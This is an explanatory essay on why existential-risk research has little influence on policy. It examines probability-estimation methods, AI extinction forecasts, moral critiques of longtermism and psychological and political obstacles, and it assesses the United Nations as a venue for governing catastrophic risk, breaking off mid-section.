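# Why existential risk research reaches policymakers poorly, and the United Nations as a venue for governing catastrophic risk

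## The research field, its policy audience and the United Nations system

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or damage it beyond recovery. The field is small and has had that name for about twenty-five years. Its researchers come from philosophy, physics, biology, climate science, computer science and law. They write for governments as much as for one another, because governments hold most of the means to prevent a nuclear war, contain a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. Many governments have nonetheless left the research out of their planning. Because the dangers cross borders, some researchers look to the United Nations, the one political organisation to which nearly every state belongs.

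### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The field took its central term from an Oxford philosopher, Bostrom (2002), whose *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by classifying risks by scope and intensity. A risk can threaten one person, a local group or all of humanity, and its victims can either recover ("endurable") or not ("terminal"). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

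The clause about potential widens the definition a good deal. It admits outcomes in which people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

Six years later, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a broader category of risks that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They conceded that the term has no sharp definition, but gave examples on either side of the line. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars does not qualify. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars does, even if it spares some region of the world. They deliberately left the range between these examples vague. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death and both world wars. Existential risks are the most severe in the category, and they differ from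 the rest in practice because nobody could learn from the first existential catastrophe.

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes global catastrophic risk, in current usage, as the risk of an event that kills a significant share of humanity or gravely damages well-being worldwide. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly large loss that cannot be undone. Officials sometimes draw the line elsewhere. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke quotes the definitions in a 2022 United States law, under which only human extinction counts as existential. Most researchers would therefore class a permanent collapse with survivors as an existential catastrophe, but American law treats it as a lesser one.

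A hazard is the thing that could cause the catastrophe, and there is no standard list of hazards. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2023 literature review in which eight came up most often:

- artificial intelligence
- biotechnology
- climate change
- ecological collapse
- asteroids and comets
- nuclear weapons
- pandemics
- supervolcanic eruptions

Lists of existential risks vary by author and date. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction and set supervolcanoes aside as too improbable. *Global existential risks* (2023), a paper from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, includes lone bioterrorists and cosmic events such as gamma-ray bursts. It also covers the "global polycrisis", a recent addition to some lists, in which strained systems such as food, trade and migration fail together. A minister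 who consults these sources about which hazards to prepare for will get somewhat different answers.

### The size of the field

The first nuclear weapons made human extinction a public concern, through atomic scientists' warnings and mass movements for disarmament. An academic field came much later, and in 2002 Bostrom was still surprised by how little systematic work existed. Institutes followed over the next fifteen years, with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the early ones. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* dates the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute to 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2012 and the Future of Life Institute to 2014.

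In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, to measure what these and other groups had produced. They looked for the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in each document's title, abstract or, where available, full text. The search returned 3,437 documents. A fair number were unrelated to the subject, since authors also write about the existential risk to a patient or an industry.

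The team sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. It divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of documents in the dataset that cite it. A shared reference that fifty documents cite adds a fiftieth to the link between two documents, while one that only those two cite adds a half. This weighting keeps a few famous books from linking all the documents together. A clustering program then grouped the linked documents, and the team read titles and abstracts and removed the clusters that a majority of its members judged irrelevant. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Roughly half of the original documents shared too few references with the main body to enter the analysis, so the team reviewed those by hand and discussed the relevant ones separately.

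The field's output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, probably because researchers turned to COVID-19. The yearly counts still contain some false positives, but a separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend. Many of the most prolific authors belong to a handful of organisations: the Oxford institute (now dissolved), the Cambridge institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe. Authors in the United States and Britain account for around 60 per cent of publications, and artificial intelligence is the most common topic.

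The search captured only work that uses the field's own vocabulary. Research on nuclear war is decades older than the term "existential risk", seldom uses it, and forms no cluster in the results. Much technical work on AI safety appears on web forums that OpenAlex does not index. The figure of 150 documents a year therefore badly understates what scientists know about individual hazards, but it is a better measure of the effort to study them as a class.

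Catastrophic risks are worth studying together partly because they can cause similar kinds of damage. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot or aerosols and cool the climate, as Bostrom and Cirkovic point out, and in many disasters much of the damage would come from the breakdown of social order afterwards. Comparing risks also helps governments set priorities. Attention and money are scarce, and a government that looks at one danger at a time may focus on whichever has caught the public's imagination. Yet most government agencies exist to deal with particular hazards, Jehn and colleagues observe, so a researcher who compares pandemics with eruptions and nuclear war often has no obvious ministry to contact, as an epidemiologist would.

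### How research reaches a decision

Policymakers are the elected politicians, officials, diplomats and international civil servants who shape public decisions. Few of them read journals, so findings reach them through the people, bodies and procedures that scholars of government call the science-policy interface.

Risk assessments are the most regular channel. Many governments periodically rank the emergencies their country may face, and a hazard on the list is more likely to get a responsible department and a plan. In the United States, Congress went further in December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The statute, as reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §823*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send four congressional committees a detailed assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk within a year, and again every ten years. Willis, Narayanan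 and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND wrote the first assessment, which appeared after the deadline. It covers six hazards that also appear on the academic lists: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

Scientific advisers are closer to policy decisions. The British government's Chief Scientific Adviser included a chapter on existential risk in his annual report for 2014, and the Finnish government sponsored a report on the subject in 2017. In an article introduced by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Claire Craig, a co-author of the British report, writes that politicians worry about having failed to act when they should have, while scientists worry more about reporting a finding that does not hold up. Advisers have to translate between these two kinds of caution.

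In parliaments, staff usually read research before legislators do. Committee clerks, members' aides and in-house research services write the briefings and draft the questions, and a paper that none of them picks up is unlikely to reach a legislator. Researchers have occasionally set up their own channels to legislators. Three authors who had surveyed how various countries represent future generations recommended an all-party group on the subject in the British Parliament, then launched it themselves in January 2018. All-party groups are informal and have no power over bills or budgets.

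Governments also convene expert panels on disputed questions. The government chooses the members and frames the question, and it can ignore the answer.

International assessments do similar work for many governments at once. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, is the usual model. Scientists spend several years assessing the published literature, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can soften the wording, but a government that has approved each sentence cannot easily disown the result. Jehn and colleagues want comparable reports on global catastrophic risk.

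Through any of these channels, policymakers may hear research, mention it or use it, and evidence of one is not evidence of the next. They hear it when they read a paper or attend a briefing. They mention it when an official text names the work or its subject. They use it when it changes an official document, a budget, a law or an institution, and only use counts as uptake. A fair test is whether the document, budget, law or institution would be different without the research.

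The paper by Policy Horizons Canada shows that part of a government has heard of the field. It describes the researchers and their critics, and closes with the question of how governments should divide limited attention and money among threats of different likelihood and timing. It carries a disclaimer that its content does not necessarily represent the government's views. The American act is clearer evidence of uptake, because it put the field's two terms into law and gave a department a recurring duty. Whether the resulting assessment affects spending is a separate question. Use of the word "existential" is weak evidence by itself, since politicians apply it to droughts, trade disputes and the fortunes of their own parties.

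### The United Nations

The United Nations has 193 member states, and its Charter, the founding treaty of 1945, sets the limits of its authority over them. Each UN body may act only within its mandate, the task and authority that member states have given it in the Charter, later resolutions or separate treaties.

Every member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can debate almost anything, commission studies, create new bodies and open treaty negotiations. Even important questions need only two thirds of the votes cast, so no state can block a decision alone. The Assembly's resolutions bind the organisation on internal matters such as the budget, but they are only recommendations to governments.

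The Security Council holds the UN's power to bind governments. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two years. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not block a decision. All 193 UN member states must comply with the Council's decisions, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Its remit is international peace and security, which it has sometimes interpreted broadly. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The five states with a veto are also the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so the Council is least able to act against the governments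 with the largest arsenals.

The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. The Security Council recommends a candidate, subject to the veto, and the General Assembly makes the appointment. The Secretary-General can commission reports, propose reforms and bring a threat to peace before the Council, but cannot give orders to a state.

Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Meteorological Organization, do much of the technical work. Each has its own founding treaty, members, governing body and budget, and neither the General Assembly nor the Secretary-General can direct it. A few can make legally binding rules. The World Health Organization's assembly, for example, can adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. Otherwise, states bind themselves through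 treaties, which apply only to those that join. Mandates are mostly divided by hazard, much as in national governments. One agency covers disease, another covers weather, and a committee on outer space considers asteroids.

Member states fund the UN system through assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory. For the central budget, the General Assembly sets each state's share mainly by national income, up to a ceiling of 22 per cent, which applies to the United States. Voluntary contributions come from governments and foundations, often for a named project, and the World Health Organization has long depended on them for most of its income. A body can therefore have a broad mandate but lack the money to carry it out, and a large donor can steer an agency's work without winning a vote.

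This arrangement has led to two disputes. The first is about why so little of the research influences policy. Some researchers and officials blame the research itself, which they consider too speculative to believe or too general to act on. Others think human judgement and political incentives would prevent even excellent research from having an effect, and a third group blames official methods of risk assessment that leave out the largest risks. The second dispute is about whether the United Nations is the right venue for governing catastrophic risk. Supporters point to its near-universal membership and to its agencies already working on disease, food and weather. Opponents cite the Security Council veto, uncertain funding and resolutions that governments may disregard, and would rather rely on an arrangement among a few powerful states.

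## The view that the research is hard to believe and hard to use

Critics who blame the research usually start with its probability estimates. Governments rank risks partly by likelihood, so they need at least a rough idea of how probable a catastrophe is. For most of the hazards that academics list, nobody can estimate this with much confidence.

### Where the probabilities come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 numerical claims about the likelihood of existential hazards, covering 13 kinds of hazard. They used the term broadly, to include the collapse of civilisation and major catastrophes associated with it. They then compared ten methods, some in use and some only proposed, on four criteria: rigour (making good use of scarce evidence), how well the method handles uncertainty, accessibility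 (whether a small research group could apply it), and utility (whether the results would help someone choose and explain a policy). The ratings are their informal judgements.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
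| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

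The three methods that researchers can apply most easily all score low or very low for utility. One is the doomsday argument, which treats a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Such a person is unlikely to be among the very first humans, so on this reasoning humanity's future is probably not vastly longer than its past. Different versions of the argument give very different results. One gives a less than 2.5 per cent chance that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years, and another gives a 20 per cent chance that it will die out within the next century.

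Extrapolation relies on the record of past events, which can mislead when the events are rare. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of striking the Earth each year, the chance of a century without a strike is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67 per cent. An analyst with a hundred years of data would therefore most likely find no strikes and underestimate the risk. Counting near misses helps. A harder problem is that nobody would survive to record a catastrophe that ended humanity, so the absence of one from the record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

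For events without precedent, researchers often build a toy model, a very simple calculation from a few assumed steps. To estimate the risk that experiments on influenza viruses start a pandemic, they multiply the probability that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the probability that biosecurity then fails. Beard and colleagues report that two groups used this model to estimate that risk, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

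More demanding methods include fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could produce it, and Bayesian networks, which also allow for failures that make one another more likely. As of 2020, nobody had applied Bayesian networks directly to existential risk. In the review, 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

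Many sciences accept expert opinion as evidence. A few hours of training can teach most people to report their uncertainty reliably, but few researchers who offered opinion-based estimates mentioned any training or said how unsure they were. Beard and colleagues attribute much of this to concern for reputation, because admitting uncertainty makes researchers seem less credible and setting out their reasoning gives critics something to attack. They also found researchers repeating weak estimates when better ones were available. One widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic.

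Their main remedy is structured elicitation, such as the Delphi technique. A panel of experts answers questions, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their answers. They describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. At first the specialists disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked why it would be impossible, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards only one still called it impossible, and the rest reached a fair degree of agreement. The specialists would not let him quote them because they thought that even discussing such an event could harm their reputations.

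The same review contains some evidence that poor methods do not keep research away from policymakers. It notes that the media and policymakers often welcome a single person's estimate, especially from a famous academic. People also seem to respond at least as well to an overconfident survey of a few experts as to a careful one that admits its uncertainty. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British Treasury, used a subjective probability of human extinction, with no model behind it, to help set the rate at which it discounted future benefits.

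### The case against probabilities for artificial intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that governments should disregard estimates of extinction from AI altogether. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise, but argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons. If officials want to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, they have to explain the danger to the people who would lose out. A forecast that puts the risk at 10 per cent is not an adequate explanation if the forecasters cannot show how they reached that figure.

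In their account, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by personal judgement.

Estimating a risk by induction requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers. Choosing the class always involves some discretion, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps to estimate how likely a company is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

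Deduction needs a reliable model, and among existential risks only asteroids have one, because the system is purely physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers technical progress or how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have assumed that a human-level AI system would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, that would not show whether people could control the system.

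That leaves judgement, which a sceptic might accept from someone with a good record, but a record of predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented event, and nobody can check an extinction forecast afterwards. The scoring rules that forecasters use also work badly for rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both always know the true probability of an event, but G never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so exaggerates every smaller risk, sometimes enormously.

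If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecasts differ only for a fraction ε of events, where ε is G's floor (here 0.01), and only slightly in each case. F's average advantage is therefore of order ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard measures of accuracy. The scores vary by chance far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. Because chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, an observer would need around 1/ε⁴ forecasts to see F's advantage under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, that is a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score.

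Estimates that are too low, by contrast, can be penalised heavily. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability suffers an infinite penalty if it happens, so one who is torn between several small values has reason to report a higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers and forecasters both lean towards high estimates, because many AI researchers entered the field believing that AI can change the world, and people who already worry about extinction from AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, arguing that those who want to restrict freedom must prove their case, so errors that favour restriction deserve closer scrutiny.

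### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Their main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in the hazards and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on questions about the near future. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of specialists and superforecasters, and finally joined mixed groups before forecasting again. The tournament had 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument.

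Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median AI expert put the probability of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The experts also disagreed widely with one another, with a quarter giving 0.25 per cent or less and a quarter giving 12 per cent or more. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

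Those forecasts predate ChatGPT's release and are now mostly of historical interest, but some of the shorter-range questions have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers 38 questions that were resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

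Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that language models later reached on three tests. The experts had assigned 21.4 per cent and the superforecasters 9.3 per cent to the score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The figures were 25 and 7.2 per cent for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, and 43.5 and 20.1 per cent for QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

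Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters', because training in forecasting tends to help more than knowledge of the subject. These results weaken that advice on AI, but they do not show that the experts' 3 per cent is right, since success in predicting test scores is poor evidence of skill in predicting extinction. An official still has no good way to choose between the two medians, which differ by a factor of eight.

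### Acting without a good estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government policies that are useful even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. One commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high. The objection seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the estimates are weak, which is not a reason to assume that the risk is small.

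Defenders of the research also reply that governments already act under deep uncertainty. They pay for nuclear deterrence and counter-terrorism without a reliable estimate of how likely an attack is. A sceptic can answer that wars and terrorist attacks have happened before, so the public needs less persuading that they could happen again.

A cheap precaution can be worth taking even without a precise estimate of the risk. A measure that costs $100 million a year and would halve the damage from a $10 trillion pandemic would save $5 trillion if the pandemic came, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance is above 1 in 50,000. People who put the chance at 1 in 100 and at 1 in 5,000 can both vote for it. This reasoning helps less when the precaution is expensive, as a halt to AI development would be. It also fails when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, which can easily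 happen if they differ by seven orders of magnitude.

Some proposals in the literature appear cheap. Jehn and colleagues describe work on protecting the food supply after a catastrophe through national food strategies, better storage and research on foods that producers could introduce quickly. They judge the investment modest compared with the lives it could save, and the same preparations would help in several kinds of disaster. Poor probability estimates therefore do not fully explain why governments have neglected this research.

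### Who does the research, and on what

The field's concentration in wealthy countries may also limit how useful its research is. Authors in the United States and Britain write about 60 per cent of its publications, and nearly all the rest come from other wealthy countries. Almost all the main conferences take place in the same two countries. Jehn and colleagues point out that many governments have no experts of their own to consult. An official in Jakarta or Nairobi who wants advice on a global food shock may have to get it from someone who has never studied the local food system.

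About 75 per cent of the authors are men, and the ten most prolific are all men. The figures come from software that guesses gender from first names. Men make up about 85 per cent of authors in work on food security and resilience, while work on pandemics and biotechnology is closer to an even split. Jehn and colleagues argue that a narrow range of authors limits the field's contact with different policy perspectives. They also expect a more diverse field to reach sounder conclusions and attract more people.

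About a quarter of each year's publications on existential risk deal mainly with AI. Outside the field, concern seems to centre much more on climate change and nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson counted mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations digital library and found that nuclear war made up 69 per cent of them. Ecosystem collapse gets little attention from the field, although ecologists have studied it for decades. An environment ministry looking to existential risk research for help would not find much on its own subject.

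None of this proves that the field's composition makes policymakers less likely to use its research. Economics is also largely male and centred in the English-speaking world, and finance ministries everywhere use it. Of the three factors, geography has the best evidence. Two of the clearest official responses, the American statute of 2022 and the chapter by Britain's Chief Scientific Adviser, came from the countries where most of the researchers work. But Finland's government also sponsored a report, and there are too few cases to tell whether having experts nearby matters or whether these countries responded because they have large, well-funded bureaucracies.

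### Moral assumptions in the analysis

Cremer and Kemp (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field's most influential work builds contestable moral views into what looks like risk analysis. Both worked inside the field, at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, when they circulated a first version in 2021. They call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs in it. Transhumanism is the belief that there is value in moving beyond the present human form. Total utilitarianism is the belief that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being, counting people who might one day exist equally with those alive now. Strong longtermism is the belief that, in some situations, the right choice is the one with the best expected effect on the far future.

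These beliefs can determine the result of a calculation. Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves the Earth. With that estimate, a measure that cuts the probability of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today are counted, it saves eight. A finance minister who sees the first result without the assumption behind it in effect accepts a moral theory that most voters have never heard of.

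The definitions raise the same difficulty. In a later paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp observe that this standard would put a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

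The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, tried to avoid this by speaking only of humanity's "long-term potential". He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to this potential until it has been defined. The vagueness also confuses journalists, who have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, a much narrower event.

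Cremer and Kemp argue that these assumptions also affect policy advice. Ord ranks AI as the largest risk of the next century, but recommends research on making advanced systems safe instead of delaying or stopping their development. A think-tank report for British policymakers made the same recommendation. Cremer and Kemp suspect that supporters of this approach either regard the technology as inevitable or want it for other reasons. They propose studying what could kill people, and how likely it is, separately from the ethics of extinction and the question of which futures are worth having.

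This criticism has a weakness as an explanation of low uptake. Cremer and Kemp worry that the field already has too much influence, pointing to references to existential risk in a report by the UN Secretary-General and to a British prime minister who cited Ord. Policymakers can also use the findings without the philosophy. The American statute's narrower definition, for example, leaves out "potential". Jehn and colleagues cite work by Seth Baum, one of the field's most prolific authors, which concludes that near-term benefits alone justify most measures against global catastrophes. The moral assumptions matter most where they change the recommendation, as they may for AI.

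### Form and vocabulary

Much of the literature is hard to turn into instructions. Many papers that use the field's vocabulary discuss broad ideas, and few give planners details as specific as the number of people without food in the third month after an eruption. Jehn and colleagues recommend more concrete scenarios and measures, and a common framework for assessing different risks so that officials can compare them.

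Some of the work is also hard to find. Researchers on AI safety often publish on a public website, the AI Alignment Forum, and researchers on other hazards use a similar site, the Effective Altruism Forum. One attempt to collect AI safety research found only a small fraction of it in conventional academic outlets. A parliamentary researcher who has a week to write a briefing and relies on scholarly search engines could therefore miss most of the technical literature. Even if she found it, she would have to judge its quality without peer review. Posting online is faster than journal publication, which is valuable in a subject that changes within months. Preprint servers would keep most of that speed and make the work easier to find.

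The field's main term adds to the problem, because other disciplines use "existential risk" for much smaller dangers. In most of the pandemic papers that Jehn and colleagues reviewed, it means that a disease is very serious. One climate paper applies it to threats to the survival and basic needs of a single person or community. Jehn and colleagues therefore recommend "global catastrophic risk" as the name for the field, since hardly anyone uses it in another sense. A clearer label would help with searching, but this doesn't show how policymakers react to such terms.

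### What this view predicts

If the fault lies with the research, policymakers can be expected to use it more as it improves. Governments would make more use of estimates from structured panels than of one author's guess, and interest would spread as research centres opened outside the United States and Britain. Use would also vary by hazard, with asteroids featuring more in official planning than AI. Asteroid impacts have been observed and their physics is well understood, whereas every AI estimate in the 2020 review relied on opinion.

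The Stern Review and the popularity of famous academics' guesses count against a simple version of this prediction. Better methods might improve the decisions of governments that already listen without persuading any others to start. Jehn and colleagues recommend climate science as the model, but it is a difficult case for this view. It has detailed models, an agreed vocabulary for uncertainty and regular assessments with summaries that governments approve. Global emissions still rose for decades after the first of those assessments in 1990, so on climate at least, something besides the quality of the research was limiting what governments did.

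## The view that human judgement and political incentives are the obstacle

Some scholars expect research on rarer catastrophes to influence governments no more than climate science has. They think that even a study giving a probability of a supervolcanic eruption that everyone accepted would change little, because people judge rare disasters badly and politicians gain little by preventing them.

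### Posner's calculation

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, took this view in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He concentrated on four dangers: a large asteroid, abrupt climate change, an attack with an engineered pathogen, and a particle accelerator accident that would compress the Earth into a small lump. He concluded that governments should spend much more on preventing them, even though he used figures unfavourable to that conclusion.

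Jonathan Wiener (2005), a law professor at Duke University, explained the calculation in his review of Posner's book for the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. Posner valued a life at only $50,000, although the American government used about $7 million when assessing health regulations. He counted the six billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, another six billion in future generations. On these assumptions, extinction would cost $600 trillion. A danger with a one in a million chance of causing extinction each year would carry an expected annual loss of $600 million, so removing it would be worth up to that much a year.

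Wiener calls many of Posner's estimates crude, and Posner described one as a wild guess. His total is nevertheless a minimum, because it uses a low value for each life. If the economic case is strong even at that minimum, something else must explain the neglect of catastrophic risk. Posner blamed psychology and politics.

Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, explains the neglect of catastrophic risks partly by leaders' terms of office, using the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 as an example. A disaster that strikes once a century on average has about a 4 per cent chance of falling within any four-year term, so a leader who ignores it will probably get away with it. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a law article on hazardous experiments, similarly argues that politicians have little reason to consider exotic risks because nobody is likely to hold them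 to account later.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In his review Wiener called this kind of neglect a "tragedy of the uncommons", and he returned to the idea in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more until the resource is gone. A fishery usually declines slowly, with falling catches and rising prices, and fishing communities often agree on limits in time. A rare catastrophe may arrive without such warning, and if it is bad enough nobody can learn from it. Wiener attributes the neglect to unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture he gave there.

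Unavailability arises because people tend to judge how likely an event is by whether they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a supervolcanic winter. *Storylines*, a paper on how to describe climate risks, explains that people act as though a disaster is less likely than it is if they have not experienced one recently, and more likely if they have. Accurate figures do not correct this, even in people with scientific training. If so, the better probability estimates that critics of the research ask for would have only a limited effect. People also neglect familiar hazards. According to *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on such disasters, homeowners in flood-prone areas often go without insurance.

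Mass numbing is the tendency to feel less for a very large number of victims than for one. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate part of a $5 payment to a hunger charity. Those who read about a single named girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Researchers who report that a catastrophe could kill four billion people may therefore get a weaker response than a reporter who shows a photograph of one victim.

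The law underdeters catastrophic risks. Courts discourage dangerous conduct by making those responsible pay for the harm, but a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million, so on average it would save money by skipping a $50 million precaution that removed the risk. Extinction would carry no legal penalty at all because, as *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* points out, nobody would be left to sue.

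This third cause applies only to hazards that people create, because courts cannot deter natural hazards such as asteroids. It also leaves out self-preservation. A laboratory director who would die in a pandemic has a strong reason to prevent it regardless of the law, but only if she believes the danger is real.

A more serious difficulty for the psychological part of the argument is that rarity alone evidently does not make the public indifferent. Wiener himself notes research by Slovic and others in which people neglect routine dangers and exaggerate rare, dreaded ones. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, a paper on the evolution of such fears, gives the example of nuclear power, which experts regard as relatively safe and the public as very risky. It also describes how American spending on homeland security rose dramatically after the attacks of September 2001. Unavailability can account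 for the rise in spending, because everyone had seen the attacks on television. It accounts less well for the fear of nuclear power, since few people have any experience of a reactor accident.

### Whether people think extinction is special

Philosophers in the field often argue that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that killed almost everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested whether the public agrees. They questioned around 2,500 people from the British and American public and the British student population.

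The central question came from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They ranked the outcomes and then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad". Parfit chose it because extinction would also mean the loss of humanity's whole future. Schubert (2018) explained in a talk on the study that Parfit expected most people to choose the first difference, because they would think about the people who die.

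Parfit's prediction was correct. Fewer than a quarter of those who answered the plain question found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants received altered versions:

- When the question was about zebras instead of humans, a little under half found extinction uniquely bad.
- The share was similar when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, so that humanity would die out without any violent deaths.
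- A prompt to consider the long-term consequences also raised the share.
- When the question promised that a surviving humanity would have a very long and far better future, about three quarters found extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers concluded that people focus on immediate death and suffering. Someone who counts only immediate deaths will regard extinction as a quarter worse than the catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people. At equal cost, that person would rather prevent the smaller catastrophe if it were more than 25 per cent likelier. A government with the same priorities would spend on ordinary pandemics before the field's worst cases.

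Participants did, however, think that humanity should prevent its own extinction. Many people may see no urgency. In two earlier surveys that Schubert and colleagues cite, a slight majority did not expect humanity to die out, and most of the others thought extinction was at least 500 years away. In the altered versions, a sentence or two about the future changed many answers. This counts against the strongest form of this view, because it suggests that the way researchers present their work may matter. It is unclear whether ministers and officials would respond like these participants.

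### Leaving the cost to others

Governments also have a reason to neglect catastrophic risks even when they judge them correctly. Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude countries that did not pay for it. If one country stops a pandemic at its source, every other country benefits.

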